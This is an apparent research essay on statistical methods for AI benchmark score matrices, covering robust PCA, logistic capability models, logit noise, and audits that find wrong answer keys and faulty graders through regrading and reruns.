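Taking logits of the formula gives αⱼCᵢ − αⱼDⱼ. The first term is a capability times a loading, so it has rank 1. The second term is the same for every model and adds at most one to the rank. Subtracting each column's mean or median removes the second term and leaves a matrix of rank 1.

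Raw scores do not simplify this way. Suppose three models have capabilities of −2, 0 and 2, and three benchmarks have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, each with a slope of 1.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 50.0 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| Average model | 88.1 | 50.0 | 11.9 |
| Strong model | 98.2 | 88.1 | 50.0 |

The average model beats the weak one by 38, 38 and 10 points, while the strong model beats the average one by 10, 38 and 38. These two rows of differences are not multiples of each other, so the raw table has rank 3, or rank 2 after subtracting the medians. In logits, all six differences are 2. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* calls this effect of a nonlinear curve "rank inflation".

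PCP would usually treat such curvature as a second capability. Copying each model and each benchmark ten times gives a 30-by-30 matrix. After the column medians are subtracted, the largest cell of UVᵀ is 0.08, which is far enough below the λ of 0.18 to prove that the best split puts nothing in S. PCP therefore returns two factors for one capability, and the second accounts for 13% of the sum of squares. For both weak and strong models, the second factor adds 14 points to the first factor's estimate on hard benchmarks and subtracts 14 points on easy ones.

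The false factor reduces the method's tolerance for errors. Under the conditions of Hsu and colleagues, going from one factor to two halves the share of wrong cells PCP can handle in a row or column. Curvature can also produce false errors if it affects only a few cells. If one benchmark is near its ceiling for three strong models, a linear pattern may predict 104 where the correct score is 97. PCP could put the 7-point difference in S, as if a grader had been too harsh.

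A clipped line fits as well as the S-curve, so most of the curvature probably comes from scores near the ends of the scale. Leaving out saturated benchmarks might therefore remove much of it without a logit transform.

### What the logit does to noise

Taking logits straightens the logistic curve but magnifies the noise where the curve is flat, near p = 0 and p = 1. The logit changes by about 1/(p(1−p)) for each unit change in p, so a sampling error of √(p(1−p)/n) in p becomes about 1/√(np(1−p)) in the logit. The table shows the resulting error for a benchmark of 100 questions.

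| Score | Sampling error in points | Sampling error in logits | Logit change from one more correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | infinite |

Raising a score from 50% to 99% divides the noise by five on the percentage scale and multiplies it by five on the logit scale. Theorems that require the same noise distribution in every cell, such as Shen and Xia's, therefore fit neither scale. Taking the arcsine of the square root of the score makes the noise nearly constant but doesn't restore the low rank.

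The last row of the table is a rough approximation. A model with a 99% chance on each question gets all 100 right about 37% of the time, and the logit of a perfect score is infinite, so analysts have to lower perfect scores by an arbitrary amount. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fits a logit model to 4,605 scores and lowers perfect scores to 99.9%, which is 2.3 logits above 99%. Lowering them to 99.5% would make the gap 0.7. The choice barely affected that study's final estimate of how fast AI prices fall at constant capability, but it could easily change whether a single cell looks wrong.

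Grading faults also change size on the logit scale. A parsing fault that turns 80% into 1% is a drop of 6 logits. A fault that turns 99% into 90% is a drop of 2.4 logits, which is larger than the 1.8-logit drop from 80% to 40%. Once PCP has isolated an error, the size of that error has no effect, so the 6-logit drop is mainly a problem for least squares. The extra noise near the ceiling is a problem for both methods, because it affects many cells and can hide real faults.

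Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem near the guessing rate. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the appropriate transformation of a score p is log((p − c)/(1 − p)). On a two-option test with 250 questions, sampling error on this scale is about 0.22 at a score of 75% and 0.70 at 55%. If a parsing fault produces a score below c, the transformed score is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number.

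Ho and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the scores untransformed and applying a logistic function to the predictions. Their fit compares recorded and predicted scores in percentage points, so one extra correct answer counts the same at 99% as at 50%.

### Several capabilities

A logistic model can include more than one capability. Kearns fitted one with five capabilities to 4,395 AI models that had complete scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. In this "structured capabilities" model, each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the AI model's parameter count. The model also includes a separate error variance for each task, which PCA does not. Kearns argues that PCA therefore mixes the quirks of individual tasks, such as the wording of a prompt, into its capability estimates.

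Kearns fitted versions with and without logits, and with and without model size. Three of them show which change mattered.

| Scores | Model size included | Share of common variance for the largest factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size exposes the 72% factor as a proxy for size. But the middle row shows that the logit breaks up this factor almost identically without any information about size, which suggests that the logit explains the change. All three large factors in the full model also still correlate with size. In the three-by-three example, logits merged two apparent factors into one, whereas here they split a dominant factor. This split is evidence against a single capability behind these tasks, although the factors' shares also depend on how the software rotates them.

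In a second experiment, Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18, and relating them to the omitted task using the lowest 80% of its scores. The mean squared error on the top 20%, in logits, was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. Structured capabilities did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

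One task, which lists what a person did at various times of day and asks when they could have done something else, accounts for 70% of that difference. Without it, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns also computed the principal components from raw scores but the structured capabilities from logits, so the comparison changes both the extraction method and the scale of the scores. It gives no clear reason to prefer one method of extracting factors to the other.

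### Modelling single questions

Using logits of average scores assumes, as Kearns states, that all questions in a task are equally hard. If half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1, models with capabilities of 0, 3 and 6 average 50%, 75% and 98%. The logits of these averages are 0, 1.1 and 3.7, so equal steps in capability no longer give equal steps in the logit, and the rank rises again.

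Wrong answer keys also distort the logits, and the distortion is larger at high scores. If one key in ten is wrong and no model's answers match the wrong keys, a score of 50% falls to 45%, a drop of 0.2 logits, while a score of 99% falls to 89%, a drop of 2.5 logits. In the linear table of the first section, the same errors only rescaled the column.

Both problems disappear if the data include each answer. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* models the chance that model i answers question j correctly as σ(ζⱼ + xᵢ·yⱼ), where ζⱼ is the question's easiness and xᵢ and yⱼ each contain three factors. A single right-or-wrong answer has no usable logit, so the method needs a good starting point. It makes a low-rank approximation of the answers, converts that to logits and approximates again. It then re-estimates the parameters of each model and each question separately, and finally refines all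 the parameters together by gradient descent on the likelihood.

In the data on 5,055 models, the first factor depends mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second reflects two common-sense tests, and the third reflects TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The study calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of the five highest-scoring models on each factor. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places. Errors of a few points in a benchmark score could therefore change the order of the leading models.

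A single misgraded answer can do little harm in such a model. Its influence on the estimates is proportional to the recorded answer (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability, a difference that is never more than 1 in size. But a parsing failure may misgrade hundreds of answers at once. If it affected one AI model's replies to all 237 GSM8K questions in this dataset, the errors would push the estimates in the same direction, and the AI model would probably appear to be bad at mathematics. The fit would also understate the uncertainty of this result, because the likelihood treats the answers as independent given the factors.

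### How bad scores affect the index

Bounding the predictions does not make a fit robust. Ho and colleagues minimise squared error, with a small penalty on large parameter values. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks, the minimum for the Epoch index, all with the difficulty and slope of WinoGrande. Its correct score is 80% on all four, but a parsing fault records one of them as 1%. The results below leave out the penalty.

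| Fit | Fitted score | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct value | 80% | 1.39 |
| Squared error in points | 60% | 0.42 |
| Squared error in logits | 47% | −0.11 |
| Absolute error, in points or logits | 80% | 1.39 |

Minimizing squared error in points lowers the model's estimated capability by 0.97 units. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, according to Ho and colleagues, so one fault would take nearly two years of progress off the estimate. Using squared error in logits lowers the estimate further. Absolute error gives the right answer on both scales, because stretching the axis doesn't change which performance is the median of the four scores.

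Squared error would be a sensible choice if the errors were Gaussian, and Ho and colleagues tested whether they were. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but three other tests did. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is insensitive to the tails, so it could miss a handful of cells with very large errors.

A logistic model with only one capability at least cannot turn a shared grading fault into a false second factor. The fault instead affects the capability estimates, the benchmark parameters or the differences between recorded and predicted scores. Real specialities affect the same quantities. Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities,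 but a grader that favoured one developer's answer format could produce a similar pattern.

Removing suspect benchmarks can also change the capability scale while barely affecting the ranking of models. Zhu's price study refitted its scale without six linking benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one (correlation 0.998). But the estimated annual decline in log price at constant capability shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 when the capability estimates were taken at face value. Agreement between rankings is therefore weak evidence that bad scores have not distorted the estimates.

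### Keeping the best score

When a model has scores from several settings on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model can do at its best, and it protects against parsing faults that lower a score, but not against faults that raise one. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of a large downward fault and a 5% chance of a large upward one, independently of the other runs. With three runs, the highest score contains a downward fault only if all three runs do, which happens once in 8,000 cases. It contains an upward fault if any of the runs does, which happens in 14% of cases.

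The rule also turns noise into bias. With the 4.1 points of run-to-run noise calculated earlier for a 100-question benchmark, the best of two equally good runs is 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of five is 4.8 points too high. The bias is larger for models that more people have tested. The errors then no longer have the zero median that Bai and Feng require or the symmetry that d'Orsi and colleagues need.

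Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, and adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the bias. Those sources help most on benchmarks the developer left out. Where the best-score rule applies, a lower independent score cannot correct an inflated one. Zhu's study keeps repeated scores as separate observations, which at least preserves the differences between them. Taking their median would limit the effect of scores that are too high or too low.

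### A robust logistic fit

The simplest improvement is to keep the curve and change the loss. Ho and colleagues use a least-squares function from the free software library SciPy. The function also offers Huber loss, but with a default threshold of 1. Errors on scores between 0 and 1 can never exceed that, so the user would have to lower the threshold to around 0.1 for the change to have any effect. The problem would remain nonconvex, so the answer could still depend on the starting point.

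A convex version is possible if we know the number of questions nⱼ in each benchmark. Let yᵢⱼ be the recorded share of correct answers, and minimise

Σ nⱼ[log(1 + exp θᵢⱼ) − yᵢⱼθᵢⱼ] + τ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, where θᵢⱼ = dⱼ + Lᵢⱼ + Sᵢⱼ

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the number of correct answers, leaving out a constant. The number dⱼ is the benchmark's easiness, and τ sets the penalty on the capability factors. The sum skips missing cells. Perfect scores need no adjustment because the formula never takes the logit of a recorded score. The formula also gives less weight to logits near the ceiling.

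In this version λ is a threshold measured in questions. A cell of S is non-zero only if the prediction from L and dⱼ alone would miss the recorded number of correct answers by more than λ, and S then absorbs the excess. With 100 questions and λ = 15, a fault that turned 80% into 1% would put −3.0 logits into S if L stayed at its correct value. The remaining pull on L would be 15 questions instead of 79. Sampling error, counted in questions, grows with √n, so λ should be larger for longer benchmarks.

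This would combine the logistic model's low rank with PCP's separate error component, but the exact-recovery theorem does not cover it, and the user would have to choose two penalties, whereas PCP leaves none to choose. A guessing floor would make the problem nonconvex again. nⱼ has no obvious value on benchmarks without right-or-wrong questions. Near the ceiling, a threshold of 15 questions would also miss the fall from 99% to 90%, although chance alone would almost never produce that fall.

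## The case for correcting the grading itself

PCP, least squares and logistic models all start from final scores. Suppose two AI models have the same scores, but one cannot program and the other wrote correct programs that the extraction code misread. A person can tell them apart by reading their answers, but none of these methods can.

Advocates of regrading conclude that the effort should go into checking the answers. Regrading replaces a wrong score with a measured one, whereas the sparse component S only gives an estimate of the error that depends on the rest of the score matrix. Regrading also identifies the cause of the error, so one fix can correct every model's score on the same benchmark.

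### What regrading needs

Regrading needs stored answers, correct answer keys and a grader that someone has checked. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) regrades answers to 96 tax questions from LegalBench, for which all three were available. The published scoring code deletes decimal points, so it reads a correct answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects it. It also rejects every answer of zero, even when zero is correct. Repairing the code, without running any model again, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91 for each of three models and moved GPT6 Luna from first place to last.

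PCP would have missed nearly all of this error. The three scores rose by 86, 81 and 83 points, so median centring would have left no more than about 3 points of error in any cell.

If an auditor changes a question, such as by adding a missing rule, models need to answer it again because their old answers were to a different question. Xiao and Cai therefore separate these corrections from corrections to answer keys and scoring code, which allow the existing answers to be rescored.

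The new grader can be wrong too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven faults in the code of a benchmark audit, six from older code and one introduced during a repair. One fault put the correct answer first in every TruthfulQA question, which rewards models that tend to pick the first option, and a Qwen model got a perfect score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

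A second reviewer can at least reduce false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any other model's answers, and it raised 136 objections. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key but still agreed with 125 of them. Both reviewers were models, so they may share mistakes.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Checking every key is expensive, so auditors use patterns in the answers to decide where to look. Land collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. If a key is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. The detector tests this with a logistic curve that has a floor and a ceiling:

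P(model m matches the key on question i) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ)σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

The ability θₘ, difficulty bᵢ and slope aᵢ work as in the Epoch index. The floor cᵢ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling dᵢ is the chance that an extremely strong one does.

Land first estimates the models' abilities from questions on which generally better models do better. The detector then holds those abilities fixed and fits two curves to each question, the first with the ceiling forced to 1 and the second with it forced to 0. It flags the question if the second curve has a higher average log-likelihood per answer.

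For example, suppose the weaker half of the models match a question's key 50% of the time and the stronger half 10% of the time. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall as ability rises, so its best fit is flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A curve with a ceiling of 0 can pass through both 50% and 10%, for an average of −0.51. The difference is +0.10, so the detector flags the question.

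The analysis flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspect questions, excluding subjective cases, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4, not human experts, made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel, but removing it barely changed the ranking of suspect questions.

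The detector has high precision but may find only a little over half of the faulty questions. If the 3% error rate applies to all 18,290 unflagged questions in the fit, about 550 of them are faulty, compared with about 710 of the flagged questions. A much simpler rule, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key, had only slightly lower precision, at 79% over the same number of questions.

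Fitting cannot reveal grading errors on questions where all the models give the same answer, because there is no pattern to fit. Land removes 1,685 of these questions before fitting and separately examines those where every model disagrees with the key. Such disagreement can be strong evidence that the key is wrong. In *From Small to Large*, at least eight of twelve models gave the same non-key answer to 94 questions that none had solved, and both reviewers rejected the key for 59 of them.

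The detector is subject to the same ambiguity as PCP. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose keys Land treats as correct because experts had validated them. It probably flagged these questions because weaker models guessed while stronger models converged on a tempting wrong answer. Land therefore calls the output "a review queue and not a relabeling".

### Finding faulty graders

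Grading can fail because the answer key is wrong, or because the grader rejects correct answers even when the key is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for both faults. Its method starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average contains everything the answers reveal about ability, a single ability lies behind all the questions, and models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the others is therefore suspect.

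Experts reviewed the 50 most suspect questions in each of nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of them were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, so it can wrongly flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill and correlates poorly with the rest. It also needs a varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

To reduce the experts' work, they gave OpenAI's o1 each question with its answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to identify faults. They tested this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. About 30 were invalid, about 28 of them (93.3%) because of grading faults. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Wrong keys and ambiguous wording each accounted for about one invalid question. Human checks confirmed that 98% of the questions o1 flagged were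 invalid.

An audit of only the questions and answer keys would have missed those 28 faults. The faults also affect models unequally, because some models write "$7.00" more often than others, so part of the error belongs in S. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

### Corrected scores on hard benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, contains faulty questions and answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with help from models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then compared models' accuracy on the original and corrected text-only questions.

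| | Original (%) | Corrected (%) | Change in points | Change minus the median change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | +7.78 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.8 | +7.85 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | +9.95 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 | 38.8 | +8.80 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.00 | 38.2 | +8.20 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.4 | +11.50 | +2.7 |
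| Grok 4.1 | 19.94 | 29.0 | +9.06 | +0.3 |

On questions with a repaired statement or answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Over the whole benchmark, the typical score was about nine points too low, but the part of the error that varied between models was at most 2.7 points (last column). No rank-based method could have found the part shared by all models.

The correction also left the order of the models unchanged, apart from breaking a tie. Removing the 125 disputed questions in *From Small to Large* raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and likewise changed the order only by separating a tied pair. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the best of 103 models gained 8 points, but the rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was 0.90. Wrong answer keys often matter little for deciding which model is better, but they do matter for judging how close models are to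 solving a benchmark.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) reports larger changes. Physicists examined 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They attributed 143 of the rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. After correction, the model's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

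That rise is hard to interpret, because the corrected version leaves out 86 of 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. Removing those failures alone would raise the score from 47.3% to 82%. The audit also examined only rejected answers, so it could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, gives better evidence. Experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped one. Six models then gained 16 to 32 points, and Kimi K3 fell from first place to third. With so few questions, chance could explain the changes among the leaders, but the wide range of gains suggests that faulty questions do not always affect models equally.

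### Scores without answers

Outsiders cannot regrade most published scores, because developers usually publish a table of results without the models' answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took about half the scores in their matrix from sources other than the model's developer, but those sources may not provide the answers either.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues say in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) that standardised data on individual questions is rare. Their shared repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and records whether the developer or someone else ran each evaluation. Contributors can choose whether to include the prompts, answers and grades. Land has deposited the answers from all 114 models there.

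When the answers are missing, outsiders can often run the model again. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that evaluating a model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, so repeating all 2,604 scores in their matrix is unrealistic, but repeating a few dozen is feasible.

Ansari and colleagues show that this can work even without the official answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on the 70 problems of the physics benchmark CritPt, but did not publish grades for individual problems. Physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the problems and ran the model again. It scored 82.6% on these before they had repaired any question. Even if it had failed all 14 remaining problems, it would have scored 66% overall, so the choice of problems cannot explain the gap. The new run gave the model tools and used a different grader, so these differences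 may explain part of the gap.

A rerun also produces new answers, which add sampling error. Using the earlier figure of 4.1 points for run-to-run noise on a 100-question benchmark, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A change of 8 points would therefore be weak evidence of a grading error.

The remedy is to grade the new answers twice, once with the original grader and once with the checked one. If the two scores differ, the cause must be the grading, because the answers are the same. If they agree but differ from the published score, the cause is probably chance, the set-up or a change in the model. This test is impossible if the original grader is private, and some models are no longer available to rerun.

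### Choosing which scores to rerun

If outsiders can afford to rerun only a few dozen scores, they need a way to choose them. PCP and regrading then become two stages of one procedure:

1. Fit PCP to the centred and scaled matrix, using a version that skips missing cells, and convert S back to points.
2. Divide each cell of S by the standard deviation expected between two runs, and rank the cells by absolute value. A 10-point error then counts for more on a benchmark of 5,000 questions than on one of 30.
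3. Regrade the stored answers for the highest-ranked cells. If there are none, rerun the model and keep its answers.
4. If the grading was wrong, repair it and regrade every model with stored answers on that benchmark. If it was right, accept the score as a real strength or weakness.
5. Put the corrected scores into the matrix and fit it again.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) recommends a similar loop for individual questions, in which reviewers fix or remove the most suspicious ones, rescore the models and repeat.

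Least-squares residuals could also supply the ranking, and with a single error they often point to the same cell as PCP. PCP's advantage should appear when a large error hides a smaller one. In the invented table of four models, Model B's coding score was 40 points too low. Suppose that Model C's score on agent tasks is also 12 points too high and that the loadings are again known.

| | Error in the recorded score | Least-squares residual | Absolute-error residual |
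| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model B, coding | −40 | −27.7 | −40 |
| Model B, mathematics | 0 | +14.8 | 0 |
| Model C, agent tasks | +12 | +11.4 | +12 |

With enough money for two reruns, someone using least squares would check Model B's coding and mathematics scores, even though the mathematics score is correct. Someone using absolute error would check the two scores that are wrong.

The closest published test is in *DualEval* (2026), which used a table of models' results on individual questions. It changed between 0.5% and 5% of the entries, turning weak models' failures on hard questions into successes, and then looked for the changed entries among the largest residuals. Residuals from a fit to clean data worked best, but those from a fit to the contaminated data still beat random guessing. A real audit has only contaminated data, which is a reason to prefer a robust fit. The test was fairly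 easy, because the study placed its errors where a success was least likely.

### Judging the choice

A fair test would regrade three equally long lists of cells: those with the largest errors according to PCP, those with the largest least-squares residuals, and those chosen at random. It would compare the lists by hit rate, the share of cells whose scores change by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as 5 points. The regraders should not know which list a cell came from.

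The random list shows whether the flags are informative. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* when they searched for contradictory human ratings of AI answers. An AI judge confirmed 18 of 70 flagged pairs (25.7%) and 4 of 70 random ones (5.7%). Without the control, the 25.7% rate might have meant only that contradictions were common or that the judge was lenient.

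Beating the random list would not justify using PCP if least squares did equally well. For a fair comparison, each least-squares residual should come from a fit that leaves out the score being predicted, because a wrong score included in the fit pulls the prediction towards itself. The two methods will probably flag many of the same cells, and only the cells flagged by one method alone can show which is better. Suppose each list has 100 cells and they share 60. If regrading changes 12 of the 40 cells that only PCP flagged and 6 of the 40 that only least squares flagged, chance would still produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. A convincing test may therefore need several hundred regraded scores.

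A grading fault that affects a whole benchmark can make even a randomly chosen cell count as a hit. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, every score in the table above changed by more than 5 points, enough to count as a hit. The study should therefore also report hit rates after subtracting each benchmark's median change, which requires regrading several models per benchmark. With that adjustment, none of the seven scores would be a hit. The raw changes in the random list would still estimate how common grading errors are across the whole matrix, including those that PCP cannot detect.

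## Whether grading errors are heavy-tailed, independent and centred on zero

PCP assumes that large errors are rare and scattered, and Bai and Feng's version assumes that errors are independent and have a median of zero. Two audits from late 2026 contain enough data to check these assumptions for the benchmarks they cover.

### Small typical errors and some enormous ones

Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and found 15 recurring kinds of fault. Some are faults of set-up rather than grading, but they affect the same cells. For example, RedSage-Bench's software cuts off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning that contains a line break, so the software cut off its answers and it scored 0%. Without the cut-off it scored 85.9%. SecEval limits replies to five tokens (word fragments), but the service that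 runs GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The grader then searched the error messages for answer letters and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, the score is 81.4%.

RedSage-Bench also grades the same replies under more than one rule. One requires an exact match with the key, and another requires only that the reply begin with the right answer. The median gap of 1.3 points and the largest gap of 79.7, both given earlier, are differences between these two scores. Six models have gaps below 2 points, four have gaps above 24, and none fall in between. The models therefore form two groups, those that reply in the form the exact-match rule requires and those that don't, whereas a Cauchy distribution thins out gradually.

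To see how the faults affected the scores, Berriche and colleagues reran the models with standardised software that uses a language model to judge the answers. A second judge model agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts. Their table of original and standardised scores is probably the closest yet to a score matrix with known errors. Both versions grade 19 of the 23 tasks by accuracy, which gives 190 pairs of scores. If we treat the original score minus the standardised one as the error, the median size is 3.2 points. 46 errors (24%) are larger than 20 points, and the largest is 91.2. If the errors were Gaussian with the same median size, the largest would be 19 standard deviations from zero.

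These errors are approximate because the models generated new answers for the standardised run, and because Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct some original code that the benchmarks' makers had not released.

Hasan and Lwowski avoid the first problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing only how the grader handles replies it cannot read. They tested five models on eight image benchmarks. Across the 40 model-benchmark pairs, scores changed by a median of 1.2 points and a maximum of 30.3. The maximum was on ScienceQA, where they regard the size of the effect as specific to their prompt. The next largest change was 22.0 points.

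Both audits therefore show errors that are heavy-tailed in the loose sense. It is less clear whether the low-rank pattern survives such errors. The first principal component explains 95.25% of the variance in the cybersecurity scores, but this is weak evidence for a capability factor because Berriche and colleagues standardised each model's scores instead of each benchmark's, which leaves task difficulty in the data. Average standardised scores on the 19 tasks range from 3% on the hardest to 92% on the easiest, and these averages alone explain about 92% of the variance.

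The 95.25% figure also probably describes the repaired scores. For one component to dominate ten models that strongly, every pair of models would need a correlation above about 0.5, but in the original scores Gemma-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate at only 0.31 across the 19 tasks.

### Errors that mostly lower scores

Of the 46 errors in the cybersecurity table that exceed 20 points, 45 made the original score too low. The other made it too high because the benchmark's code left unreadable replies out of the average. Gemma-4 gave two readable replies out of 1,000 on that task, both correct, and scored 100%. Over all 190 pairs, the mean error is −13.3 points and the median is −1.5.

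An example shows why the mean and median differ so much. Suppose a grading fault lowers 10% of scores by 40 points, and the other errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The mean error is 10% of −40, or −4. Half of all errors lie below the median. The faulty scores supply 10 percentage points of that half, so the other 40 must come from the remaining 90% of scores. The median is therefore the point with 40/90, or 44.4%, of the Gaussian errors below it, which is 0.14 standard deviations below zero, or −0.28 points. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of faulty scores, with the same Gaussian noise added to the faulty scores.

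| Share of scores that fall by 40 points | Mean error | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −4 | −0.28 |
| 25% | −10 | −0.86 |
| 40% | −16 | −1.9 |
| 60% | −24 | −38 |

A method that relies on a median of zero is almost unaffected by one-sided faults as long as they are rare. This favours absolute error over Wang and Fan's method, which needs a mean of zero. A shift of −0.28 in every cell would not change the ranking of the models. But the method is no longer protected from one-sided faults once a fault affects half of the scores it has to compare. On SecEval, five of the ten models lost more than 20 points and the median error is −23.

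Hasan and Lwowski show that the direction of a grading error depends on the benchmark's code. Some graders pick an option even when a reply is unreadable. This can only add credit compared with marking the reply wrong, so none of the 40 changes above is negative. The 22-point change was a gain for Llama-3.2-11B on MMAD, the industrial inspection benchmark whose grader picks the option spelled most like the reply.

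The medical benchmark PMC-VQA uses a similar rule, but applies it to every reply, including those its code has already read correctly. There the rule lowered the same Llama model's score by 19 points and raised Pixtral-12B's by about 7.5. Checks of the models' answers by people and a judge model confirmed that graders both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In samples made up mostly of unreadable replies, the MMAD grader wrongly accepted 62% of Pixtral's replies and wrongly rejected none, while the PMC-VQA grader wrongly accepted 8% of Llama's and wrongly rejected 31%.

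Bai and Feng's theorem needs the error in each cell to have a median of zero. Errors of both signs may bring the median of a whole matrix close to zero even when this condition fails. If a model always replies in the same style and the grading code always misreads that style, the fault will recur in every run, and that cell's error might have a median of −40 however many times the test is repeated. The assumption can still hold if we treat the choice of faulty cells as random. It is more natural to put recurring faults in S, where PCP allows errors of any size and sign, and to apply the zero-median assumption only to sampling error.

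### Faults that cluster by model and by benchmark

The errors fit the independence assumption much less well than the other assumptions. The next table gives the size of the errors for each model over the same 19 tasks.

| Model | Median error, in points | Largest error | Tasks with an error above 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 81.7 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 1.0 | 35.9 | 4 |
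| Llama-3.3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 2 |
| Foundation-Sec | 3.2 | 84.2 | 4 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 6.4 | 86.9 | 3 |
| Primus-Merged | 11.0 | 70.4 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 15.9 | 72.2 | 8 |
| Gemma-4 | 40.0 | 91.2 | 16 |

If each cell independently had a 24% chance of a large error, the chance that any of the ten models would have 16 or more large errors would be less than one in a million. Gemma-4 has the lowest average of the ten in the original scores (37%) and the third highest in the standardised scores (75%). A low-rank fit to the original scores would represent Gemma-4 as a weak model.

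The image benchmarks show the same clustering. All seven changes above 8 points belong to Pixtral and Llama, the two models that most often describe the picture instead of choosing an option. A model that answers in the requested format can still be misgraded. Hasan and Lwowski tested a reasoning model that always used the requested format on MMAD, and its score differed by 9.5 points depending on whether the code kept the first or the last option letter in the reply.

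Models in the same family share answer-formatting habits. In Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), engineers re-evaluated 3,751 models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems after replacing the code that reads and compares answers. The average score rose by 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old code could not read. Many models on such a leaderboard are modified copies of one another, so a single fault can lower hundreds of rows in the same column.

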